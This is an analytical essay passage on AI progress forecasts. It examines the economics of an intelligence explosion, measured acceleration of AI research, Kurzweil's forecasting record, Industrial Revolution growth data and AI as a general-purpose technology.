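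With r at 1.2, software quality grows hyperbolically and the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years, though real software would run into limits before then. With r at 0.7, AI still replaces every human researcher, but there is no explosion. More chips would shorten the times in every column.

Twenty-four doublings of software quality would roughly fill the gap between the 70-fold gain now projected from hardware prices for 2045 and Kurzweil's billionfold gain. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, these doublings would be complete in 2033, in 2041 or effectively never, depending on a fairly small difference in r. However, it is doubtful that software can improve that much, since one H100 could then train a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B in about two hours.

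### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Many economists would expect a low r, because research generally becomes harder as a field matures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity was falling in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

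This evidence weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. An eighteenfold rise over some forty years is growth of about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings in transistors, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but if better chips had supplied the extra researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. The same kind of calculation gives an r of only about a third for the American economy as a whole. The value of r depends on the field, and neither figure is for AI software.

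The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion is much weaker than its supporters think. He holds that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers gives little reason to believe gains in intelligence will stay proportionate. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

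Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, and the word "proportionate" needs numbers to support it. His point about linear gains is less convincing, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess rating that rises by the same number of points each year looks unimpressive on a graph, yet after enough years the program never loses to a human. The value of r depends on how much better each model is than the last at AI research, which a chess rating does not measure.

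In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence closer to AI. They compared the growth of research effort with improvements in software efficiency and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition but about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers everything from a rapid explosion to progress that soon slows, so it shows only that an explosion is a serious possibility.

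### Experiments and chips

Even a high r might not be enough if AI research needs something that extra researchers cannot supply. Developers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. A laboratory that added a million automated researchers but no chips might just have a longer queue for experiments.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, because a smaller training run can then produce a result that once required a large one. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failures early and learn more from small models. Developers do have to retrain their systems to benefit from new methods, but Eth and Davidson think this would slow the acceleration without preventing it. These replies are good if small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they don't, researchers still need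 the largest runs their hardware allows, and those runs don't take less compute as the largest models grow.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to test whether researchers can replace computing in AI research. When they assumed that experiments of any size are useful, they found that researchers could readily replace computing, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6. When they assumed that useful experiments must be near the size of the largest models, the elasticity fell to roughly zero, meaning that extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing. The result depends more on which assumption is used than on anything in the data.

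OpenAI's September report gives some support to the pessimistic side. It describes computing as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. When the company restricted work on its Astra models in August, those models' share of the chips in one type of training fell by 59% in a week, and researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. This is consistent with researchers having more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, though it does not show how valuable those experiments were.

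People can be the bottleneck too. OpenAI also says that the tasks AI is least able to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that agents still do very little high-level planning. Checking results takes time as well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of its October mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others that same day.

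### How much AI speeds up AI research now

OpenAI reported in November that agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers chose to delegate to them, up from 23% in March. This is the best-known measure of how much research AI can do. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

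The mix of tasks changed, so some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Naam's comparison implies that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on research tasks of about 12 minutes. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited the company's coding agent with helping to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, but complained about the agents' judgement.

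These figures show how much research input AI can supply, but they don't measure r, which is how much better the software becomes each time that input doubles. Even if agents could complete every task unaided, progress would jump and then gradually slow if r were 0.7. Automating part of the work also has a limited effect while people do the rest. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people took as long as before on the other half, research would go only twice as fast.

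A better measure is the pace at which the models improve. METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. Its main estimate, according to The Rundown AI, is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies.

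Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR also had no control group, so it could not observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns have appeared so far. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The finding counts against a very low r, which should have made progress visibly harder by now. But Anthropic has been adding chips, staff and AI labour at the same time, and rapid growth in inputs can hide diminishing returns for years, as it did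 in the chip industry.

A doubled pace also fits both columns of the table where r is not 1. In that model, the rate of software progress depends on how fast new research arrives relative to the amount already done. If AI doubles the flow of research, progress doubles at first whatever r is. Later, if AI does all the research, the pace would keep rising with r at 1.2 even if Anthropic stopped buying chips, but would start to fall with r at 0.7.

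## How accurate Kurzweil's forecasts have been

Many people trust Kurzweil's dates because of his record, whatever they think of his calculations. He has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and by his own assessment 86% of one large batch came true. That record might justify some trust in 2029 and 2045 even where his arithmetic is weak, but volunteers who assessed the same forecasts gave him half that score or less.

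### Kurzweil's own marks

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories together make up 86% of the predictions. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two, which he thought fair because the book had made its forecasts by decade.

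Kurzweil interpreted his own wording generously when he judged his predictions. He had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct partly because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on a person's desk to get close to a dozen, and expected multi-core processors to take the total past twelve because he treated each core as a computer.

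Kurzweil also marked as correct his forecast of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" over the ten years to 2009, although that period ended in the worst recession since the 1930s. He relied on the forecast's qualifying phrase, "despite occasional corrections". According to his own table, American GDP per head grew by 9.5% after inflation in that decade, or 0.9% a year, which is less than half the long-run rate. GDP per head fell in both 2008 and 2009. He argues that GDP misses most improvements in quality, since nobody could have bought a 2009 iPhone in 1999 at any price. This is a reasonable criticism of GDP, but it leaves no way to check the prediction.

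The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong. One of them was that falling prices would spread from computers to the rest of the economy, but Kurzweil's table shows the general price level rising by 27%.

Sources also differ on the number of predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and marked 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct. The claim has also broadened as people repeat it. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis describing the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil has made since the 1990s, although they come from one book and concern one year. Kurzweil told Fortune that 78% were right "exactly to the year" (Lev-Ram, 2017, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology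 Stealing Your Job*), which contradicts his earlier defence that he had forecast by decade.

Forecasters often give their own predictions high marks. The futurist Andy Hines reports in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that he found 88% of his own forecasts correct or essentially correct.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He explained the method in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through two online forums. Eighteen people signed up, and the nine who took part made 531 assessments. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false.

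Armstrong told the volunteers to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, even though that was two years late. He asked them not to mark Kurzweil down for obvious predictions or give him the benefit of the doubt on vague ones. They were to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood by each statement, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, followed nearly the same instructions.

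In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

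Most of the remaining statements were ones that Kurzweil called partially correct or the volunteers could not decide.

The volunteers may have marked Kurzweil lower than he marked himself partly because they knew less. A volunteer who had never heard of a product could mark a true statement false, whereas Kurzweil's staff had searched for examples. One reader suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to mark again, which would have been a good test. Marks also depend on how strict the marker is, and another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, gave him only 10–20%. Lateness does not explain the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers', because the two-year allowance covered most of what he called essentially correct.

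In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh treated the poor self-assessment as a reason to doubt his later predictions. Their doubt is reasonable, because a forecaster cannot learn from mistakes he does not notice.

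The results for 2019 are worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, and judged all five false. These concerned related technologies, namely three-dimensional phone calls, lifelike virtual presence and artificial touch, including sex at a distance. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong had told the volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered because Kurzweil had expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely, as they briefly did in 2020 because of a pandemic he had not predicted.

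### A hit, a miss and a disputed case

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The forecast is easy to grade because there is only one world champion and the rules decide who wins. It also suited Kurzweil's method. Chess programs were rated on the same scale as human players, and their ratings had been rising for years, so he could extend the trend to the champion's level.

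Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 drivers on long journeys would let their cars lock on to sensors in "intelligent roads" and sit back, though most local roads would still be conventional. In 2010 he rated this prediction "Wrong (about ten years off)". In 2017 he described it to Fortune as a prediction of self-driving cars that was "not completely wrong", because experimental ones had existed in 2009.

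Self-driving cars arrived, but not in the way Kurzweil described. They carry their own sensors and do not need special roads. Waymo, the leading American operator, also sold driverless rides on city streets for years before it offered the public rides on motorways, the reverse of the order he expected. A grader who considers only whether cars would drive themselves will call the prediction about a decade late, but one who grades the original wording will call it wrong. The score changes again if the prediction is split up, because Armstrong's list has the part about local roads as a separate statement and Kurzweil could earn a mark for predicting that those roads would stay conventional.

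In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would be in use, with a tiny laser projecting images onto the wearer's retinas. He later marked the prediction correct because some US Army units had such displays and Japanese companies were making them. He listed NEC's version among products that consumers could already buy, but elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that it was due for release in late 2010.

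If "used" means that somebody somewhere uses them, Kurzweil's 1999 prediction about laser glasses was right, but there was very little demand for them ten years later. He made a much bolder version of the forecast in his March 2002 remarks, *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002). He said that by 2009 "computers will disappear", glasses and contact lenses would write images onto people's retinas, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world. That forecast was plainly wrong, but it is not one of the 147 because he made it outside the book.

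### How much a good score would prove

Even if the 86% were accurate, it would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the predictions come true or fail together. Nine of the 147 are versions of one prediction, that people will buy or rent books, music and films as downloads. Kurzweil marked eight of these correct and one essentially correct. He deserves credit for foreseeing this in the 1990s, when people bought music on discs, but it was a single insight. Counting it once would leave his score at about 86%, but that score would rest on fewer separate successes. Related predictions also fail together, as the five about virtual contact did in 2019.

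Some predictions were also much safer than others. Kurzweil earned full marks for writing that the United States would remain the dominant military power and that household robots would exist but not yet be fully accepted. A fair assessment would compare his record with those of others who made equally detailed forecasts at the time, but there were hardly any. One reader of Armstrong's study proposed using a 1998 book by a self-described psychic as a control group. The psychic expected a standard computer to have 128 megabytes of memory in 2008, when most new ones had at least eight times as much. Extending exponential trends, as Kurzweil does, would have avoided that mistake.

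Kurzweil answers charges of lateness by saying that his critics think he is off by decades or centuries, not just a few years. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kurzweil loses his bet with Mitchell Kapor, but it passes in 2033. He asks whose view of the future would then have been right. His would, if the argument is about whether machines can reach human level this century. But he took up forecasting to get the timing of inventions right, and someone who plans a product or a pension around 2029 also needs the right date.

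There is also no simple correction for his lateness. Some readers of the 2019 results suspected that his predictions take about twice as long to come true as he allows. That rule would extend his forecast for human-level AI from thirty years to sixty, giving a date of 2059, which now looks far too late.

Kurzweil's accuracy varies by subject. He predicted computing speed well over ten years. By 2009 a $1,000 computer with a good graphics card could perform about a trillion calculations per second, as he had predicted, and supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's processing speed only a few years late. One reader of Armstrong's study thought Kurzweil's forecasts about software, such as speech recognition and the wide use of neural networks, were also much more accurate than those about new hardware and biology. He did worst when the outcome depended on people changing how they live,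 or on devices that act on the body.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is mainly about software, so his record gives it some support, but he made it thirty years ahead, and his twenty-year predictions were already less accurate than his ten-year ones. His forecast that humans will merge with AI by 2045 resembles the predictions he got wrong, because it requires new hardware, new biology and people willing to put machines in their brains.

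### Holding to 2029

Kurzweil's best forecast, that AI will reach human level by 2029, has not yet come due. He made it in 1999, when by his account most experts thought human-level AI was about a century away, and he has kept to it since. Kurzweil reports that a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked attendees when a computer would pass the Turing test, and the most popular answers were 25 and 50 years. Attendees were more sceptical about machines that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, with 41% expecting these to take more than fifty years and another 41% thinking they would never exist.

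Expert opinion has moved towards Kurzweil's forecasts. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, and the researchers' combined answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In their 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2047. Some forecasters now expect machines to reach that level before 2029.

Kurzweil was therefore closer than most experts on the question that matters most to his thesis, and that should count for more than dozens of correct predictions about laptops. But it does not show that his method works. Computing became cheaper more slowly than he predicted, and nobody copied the brain. These were good reasons to move his predicted date later, but doing so would have made his forecast less accurate.

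### The Maes–Garreau law

A different objection is that people who forecast a singularity choose a date when they will still be alive to benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. The predicted dates fell around the time each of them would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, favourable predictions about future technology tend to fall at the latest possible date within the forecaster's lifetime.

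In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea by comparing 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with each forecaster's life expectancy. The predicted dates were scattered widely before and after the forecasters' expected deaths, with no cluster near the end of life. Forecasters of all ages most often said that AI was 15 to 25 years away. This could explain what Maes saw, since a fifty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years will predict that it arrives when he is seventy, whether or not he hopes to be uploaded.

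The same study reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The error did not affect the study's comparison with lifespans. In a talk on the study, Armstrong advised forecasters to widen their error bars, whereas Kurzweil usually gives a single year.

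Kurzweil fits the law poorly. He will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, an age few men reach. He also chose 2029 thirty years in advance, longer than the usual 15 to 25. Vinge (1944–2024) fits better, since his predicted range ended in 2030, when he would have been 86.

The law is hard to apply to Kurzweil because he expects medicine to keep him alive long enough to see whatever he predicts. In the 2002 remarks, made when he was 54, he said that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by about two years over the whole decade. In his 2024 book, published when he was 76, he expected the most diligent people to start gaining more than a year of life expectancy per year around 2030.

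## What the Industrial Revolution changed, and how fast

Kurzweil's dates are still in the future, but the Industrial Revolution, which economists compare with AI, ended nearly two centuries ago, and historians have measured it in detail. Many people are surprised to learn that British income per person grew by less than half a per cent a year during that period, and that growth had begun long before steam engines supplied much of the power. Almost everyone who predicts that AI will bring a similar revolution expects faster growth than that.

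### Machines, coal and factories

Several changes happened together in Britain between about 1760 and 1840. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered frame for spinning cotton, and James Watt patented an improved steam engine. Mill owners gathered workers in factories, ironmakers replaced charcoal with fuel made from coal, and people left farming for industry and moved to towns.

Steam power came late to most of the Industrial Revolution. The early cotton mills mainly used water power, and *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) dates the steam age to after 1830, about sixty years after Watt's patent.

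Coal became important much earlier than steam. The historian E. A. Wrigley compiled figures for energy use in England and Wales, counting the work of people and animals as well as fuel, wind and water. Coal, burned for heat, supplied about a tenth of the total in 1560 and half in 1700, twelve years before Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine. By 1850 total energy use had grown nearly elevenfold since 1700, and coal supplied 92% of it.

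### Growth before, during and after

For economists, the central change was the start of steady growth in income per person. Three sets of estimates show how slowly this growth came. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates total factor productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives GDP per head from 1086, and Crafts calculated output per worker from 1770.

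| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 1250–1600 | zero | never |
| Total factor productivity | 1600–1800 | 0.2% | 350 years |
| Total factor productivity | 1810–1860 | 0.5% | 142 years |
| GDP per head | 1086–1700 | 0.13% | 530 years |
| GDP per head | 1700–1870 | 0.48% | 145 years |
| Output per worker | 1770–1820 | 0.3% | 235 years |

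Economic growth continued to speed up after the Industrial Revolution. British income per head grew by about 1% a year between 1870 and 1913, and by roughly 2% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so the fastest growth came long after the famous inventions.

*Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), a review of the research, concludes that growth accelerated gradually, with no "take-off". Economists used to think it started faster. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Later estimates are much lower, and an earlier one by Crafts puts the average for the sixty years after 1770 at a little below 0.4%.

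According to Broadberry, British GDP per head grew slightly faster after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century than in the first half of the nineteenth. But in those earlier periods the population was shrinking, which left more land and equipment for each person, and that kind of growth cannot last. In the nineteenth century, income per head and population rose together. Bad years also became rarer and milder, which Broadberry thinks did more than fast growth to put Britain ahead of other countries.

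Crafts shows how unusual it was for wages to rise while the population grew so fast. Before the Industrial Revolution, the economy could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13% a year. In earlier times, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose slightly.

### How to measure productivity in 1300

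Nobody in medieval England kept national accounts, so Bouscasse and colleagues worked out productivity from wages and population, two of the best-recorded series. In the simplest version of their model, the real wage W depends on productivity A, the fixed amount of land Z and the number of workers L:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

The exponent α measures how much production depends on land. If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the workforce on the same land cuts the wage by 29%. If the workforce doubles and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by at least 41%.

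The three economists could estimate α from the Black Death because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose, and then both trends reversed. By 1630 wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity could not have changed much. During the seventeenth century wages began to exceed the level implied by the old relationship between wages and population.

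Bouscasse and colleagues used this method to estimate that growth began around 1600. They chose 1810 in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution and estimated only how much growth changed then, so the acceleration in 1810 is partly an assumption.

They also let land become less important to production after 1760. Before steam power, most energy came from land, as food for workers, feed for animals or wood for fires. Coal removed this dependence on land, so a growing workforce no longer reduced output per worker as much. They estimate that much of the faster growth in output came from this change, and less from faster productivity growth. If they had kept land's importance constant, they would have estimated a much larger jump in productivity in 1810.

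Other methods give different results. Gregory Clark's series for the whole economy shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 96% between 1500 and 1850. Clark's series also swings so widely that he called its fluctuations "quite inexplicable" unless they are measurement error. The slow start therefore seems fairly certain, but the exact date seems uncertain.

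### Why it happened in Britain

Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, and each explanation implies a different condition for AI to repeat it. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises useful knowledge. By the eighteenth century, European scientists and craftsmen were exchanging letters, publishing manuals and looking for ways to apply science to production. Inventors who understood why a technique worked could keep improving it, so progress did not fade as it had after earlier bursts of invention. If Mokyr is right, AI must speed up both the discovery and the use of knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 meet the first requirement, but few have practical uses yet.

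Robert Allen argues that British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by burning coal could pay for itself in Britain and lose money elsewhere. By the same logic, companies would adopt AI where it costs less than the workers it replaces. It would spread first in high-wage countries, and its progress would depend on cheap chips and electricity. But some historians doubt that British labour was so expensive. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, whose work the first cotton machines replaced, earned very little.

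Broadberry combines the two explanations by arguing that the Enlightenment shaped the society in which innovators responded to the prices they faced. This makes sense because high wages give people a reason to invent a machine, but people also need to know how to build it.

Neither explanation easily accounts for growth that began around 1600. Growth started almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and which many economists credit with making property secure. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, foreign trade, and the spread of printing and literacy. The date is early for the Enlightenment too, though Mokyr traces its ideas back to Francis Bacon, who was writing around then.

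In Wrigley's account, coal made such a difference because land had been limiting the supply of energy, and with it almost everything else. This suggests that AI could have a similar effect if skilled thinking is what now limits production, but a much smaller one if something else does.

### What people mean by a new industrial revolution

Some people who make the comparison mean only that AI is another general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity. Such a technology can transform daily life without permanently raising the growth rate. American income per head has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived.

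Economists who discuss explosive growth mean a lasting jump in the growth rate, which is rarer than a temporary rise. Britain's growth rate did rise and stay higher, but the change took several generations. One decade of fast growth would not be enough evidence of such a change, since a new technology can raise growth only while it spreads.

The Industrial Revolution changed who did the work and who was in charge, which is usually what concerns people who worry about jobs or political power. Power looms ruined the handloom weavers, factory towns gained seats in Parliament in 1832, and steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China in 1842, even though output per worker grew by well under 1% a year for most of the period. Weak GDP growth is therefore poor evidence that AI will leave work and power as they are.

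Rapid adoption of chatbots suggests that AI is a general-purpose technology, but it does not show that growth will double.

### "Ten times" in numbers

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the best-known version of this comparison. In July 2025, he predicted "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution had, but 10 times faster", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He said it would take ten years instead of a hundred, and described the combined effect as "like a 100X". The phrase "ten times bigger" comes from a newspaper interview the following month.

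Hassabis was answering a question about whether programmers should worry about their jobs, and he added that the speed of the change would make it harder for society to deal with. That remark is about upheaval, but he also expects AI to produce enough for everyone to share, which would require enormous growth.

He gave no unit for "impact". If it means income per head, a baseline is Broadberry's rate of 0.48% a year, which raises income by 61% over a century. The table shows three ways to speed this up.

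| Interpretation | Income per head after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same 61% gain in a tenth of the time | 1.6 times as high | 4.9% |
| Ten times the percentage gain (614%) in a tenth of the time | 7.1 times as high | 22% |
| Ten such centuries, one after another, in ten years | 120 times as high | 61% |

China has already achieved the slowest of these, with income per head growing by more than 4.9% a year for decades, partly because it could adopt technology that richer countries had already developed. AI would have to produce the same growth in countries that have no more advanced economy to copy.

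Only the other two rows include ten times the impact. Growth is 22% a year if "ten times" applies to the percentage gain, and 61% if it applies to the number of doublings. Economists call growth of 30% a year explosive, so 22% falls short and 61% is about twice that threshold. Even 22% is well above the 15.4% in the highest scenario that Jack Clark cited at the IMF. The figure of 100 is the ratio between the average yearly rates of change, so it adds nothing to ten times the impact and ten times the speed.

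The growth required also depends on what counts as the impact of the Industrial Revolution. British income per head is now more than ten times its 1760 level. If the impact includes all of that rise, multiplying it by ten within a decade would require far higher growth.

Hassabis repeated the claim at Stanford in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, and added that it was "probably an underestimate". He also said he was astounded by how sceptical economists are, and that they ask where the effect is in GDP. Their question is fair, because growth of 22% would be obvious within a year, while growth of 0.48% a year is slow enough for ordinary booms and slumps to hide. Hassabis can reply that the ten years have not started, because he expects artificial general intelligence around 2030. In that case GDP can't yet support or refute his claim, which rests on what he expects AI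 to be able to do.

### Doubling the growth rate

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, use the same comparison to model a much smaller change. They added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, growth in world GDP per head slows to 1.8% a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at about 2.1%, and if it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1%.

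Doubling the growth rate would still matter greatly. Over a 75-year lifetime, steady growth of 1.8% a year makes people nearly four times as rich, while 4.1% makes them about twenty times as rich. Ye and colleagues call the faster path "explosive", but 4.1% is about a seventh of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

The 4.1% is an assumption, not a result. Because direct evidence about AI was scarce, Ye and colleagues chose settings that would make growth rise about as much as it had in three earlier episodes. They took the first episode from Bouscasse and colleagues' productivity estimates and the other two from figures for world GDP per head. The last two columns apply each episode's rise in growth to the 1.8% baseline, first as the same multiple and then as the same number of percentage points.

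| Episode | Growth per year before and after | Multiple | 1.8% multiplied | 1.8% plus the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, about 1760–1840 | 0.2% to 0.5% | 2.5 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Electricity and steel, 1870–1914 | 0.54% to 1.20% | 2.24 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Computers, after 1970 | 1.20% to 2.50% | 2.08 | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The Industrial Revolution's effect on growth looks large as a multiple because earlier growth was close to zero, but it added only 0.3 percentage points a year. Adding the same amount to today's baseline gives 2.1% growth, which matches the scenario in which AI merely resembles earlier information technology. Nothing in the historical record shows that a new technology multiplies growth instead of adding to it, so the Industrial Revolution can support a forecast based on either assumption.

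The multiples also mix two measures, English productivity and world income, and the multiple for computers is doubtful. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world income per head grew by nearly 3% a year between 1950 and 1973 and more slowly in the following decades, as computers spread.

### Choosing a precedent

The climate study also shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of precedent. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it resembles earlier information technology and 0.8°C if it resembles an industrial revolution, though the evidence about AI is the same in both cases. A critic could say that people choose the precedent that supports what they already believe.

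*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues more broadly that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how history works, and much less about the technology. One of its examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration". British coal output peaked in 1913. Adams also came to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

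Fisher and Severini are right that no technical fact about AI can establish how an economy will respond to it. Since they published in January 2025, however, technical facts have settled some of the argument. Sceptics who doubted that AI could make original discoveries in mathematics were wrong, regardless of their views on history.

*Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) rejects steam as the precedent for AI and compares AI with writing and the printing press, because AI extends thought rather than muscle. It concludes that AI will bring a new productivity revolution, and quickly, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, and productivity there did not begin to grow until about 1600. Even if printing helped cause that growth, as Bouscasse and colleagues think possible, the effect took more than a century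 to appear.

But precedents are hard to avoid. A forecaster who expects growth to stay at 2% is also relying on one, the past 150 years in rich countries, and has to explain why that period is a better guide than the centuries in which growth rates changed. The British case also suggests looking at how cheap AI is, what it replaces and which bottleneck it removes. People can check all three without waiting for the national accounts.

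The British record is more useful for understanding such mechanisms than for making numerical forecasts. Countries that industrialised later could copy Britain, so there is only one independent case, and nobody can calculate from it how often a technology like steam leads to lasting growth. The British pace could also be a poor guide to AI because AI, unlike a steam engine, may be able to help design its own successors.

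## AI as a general-purpose technology like steam and electricity

Even if AI never designs its own successors, it could change the economy as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Steam and electricity both took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and steam at its peak added less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. AI is spreading faster but has had little visible effect on national productivity so far. Economists using the same formula to predict that effect have produced estimates that differ tenfold.

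### Three marks

In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and leads people to invent other things that depend on it. The steam engine met all three criteria. It was used in mines, mills and ships, became far more efficient, and made railways possible. A new drug doesn't qualify, even if it saves more lives than most inventions, because it isn't used across most of the economy.

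AI most clearly has the second mark of a general-purpose technology, continued improvement. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that the coal needed for a given amount of steam power fell about fifteenfold between the 1760s and the early twentieth century. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a fifteenfold gain takes about two and a half years.

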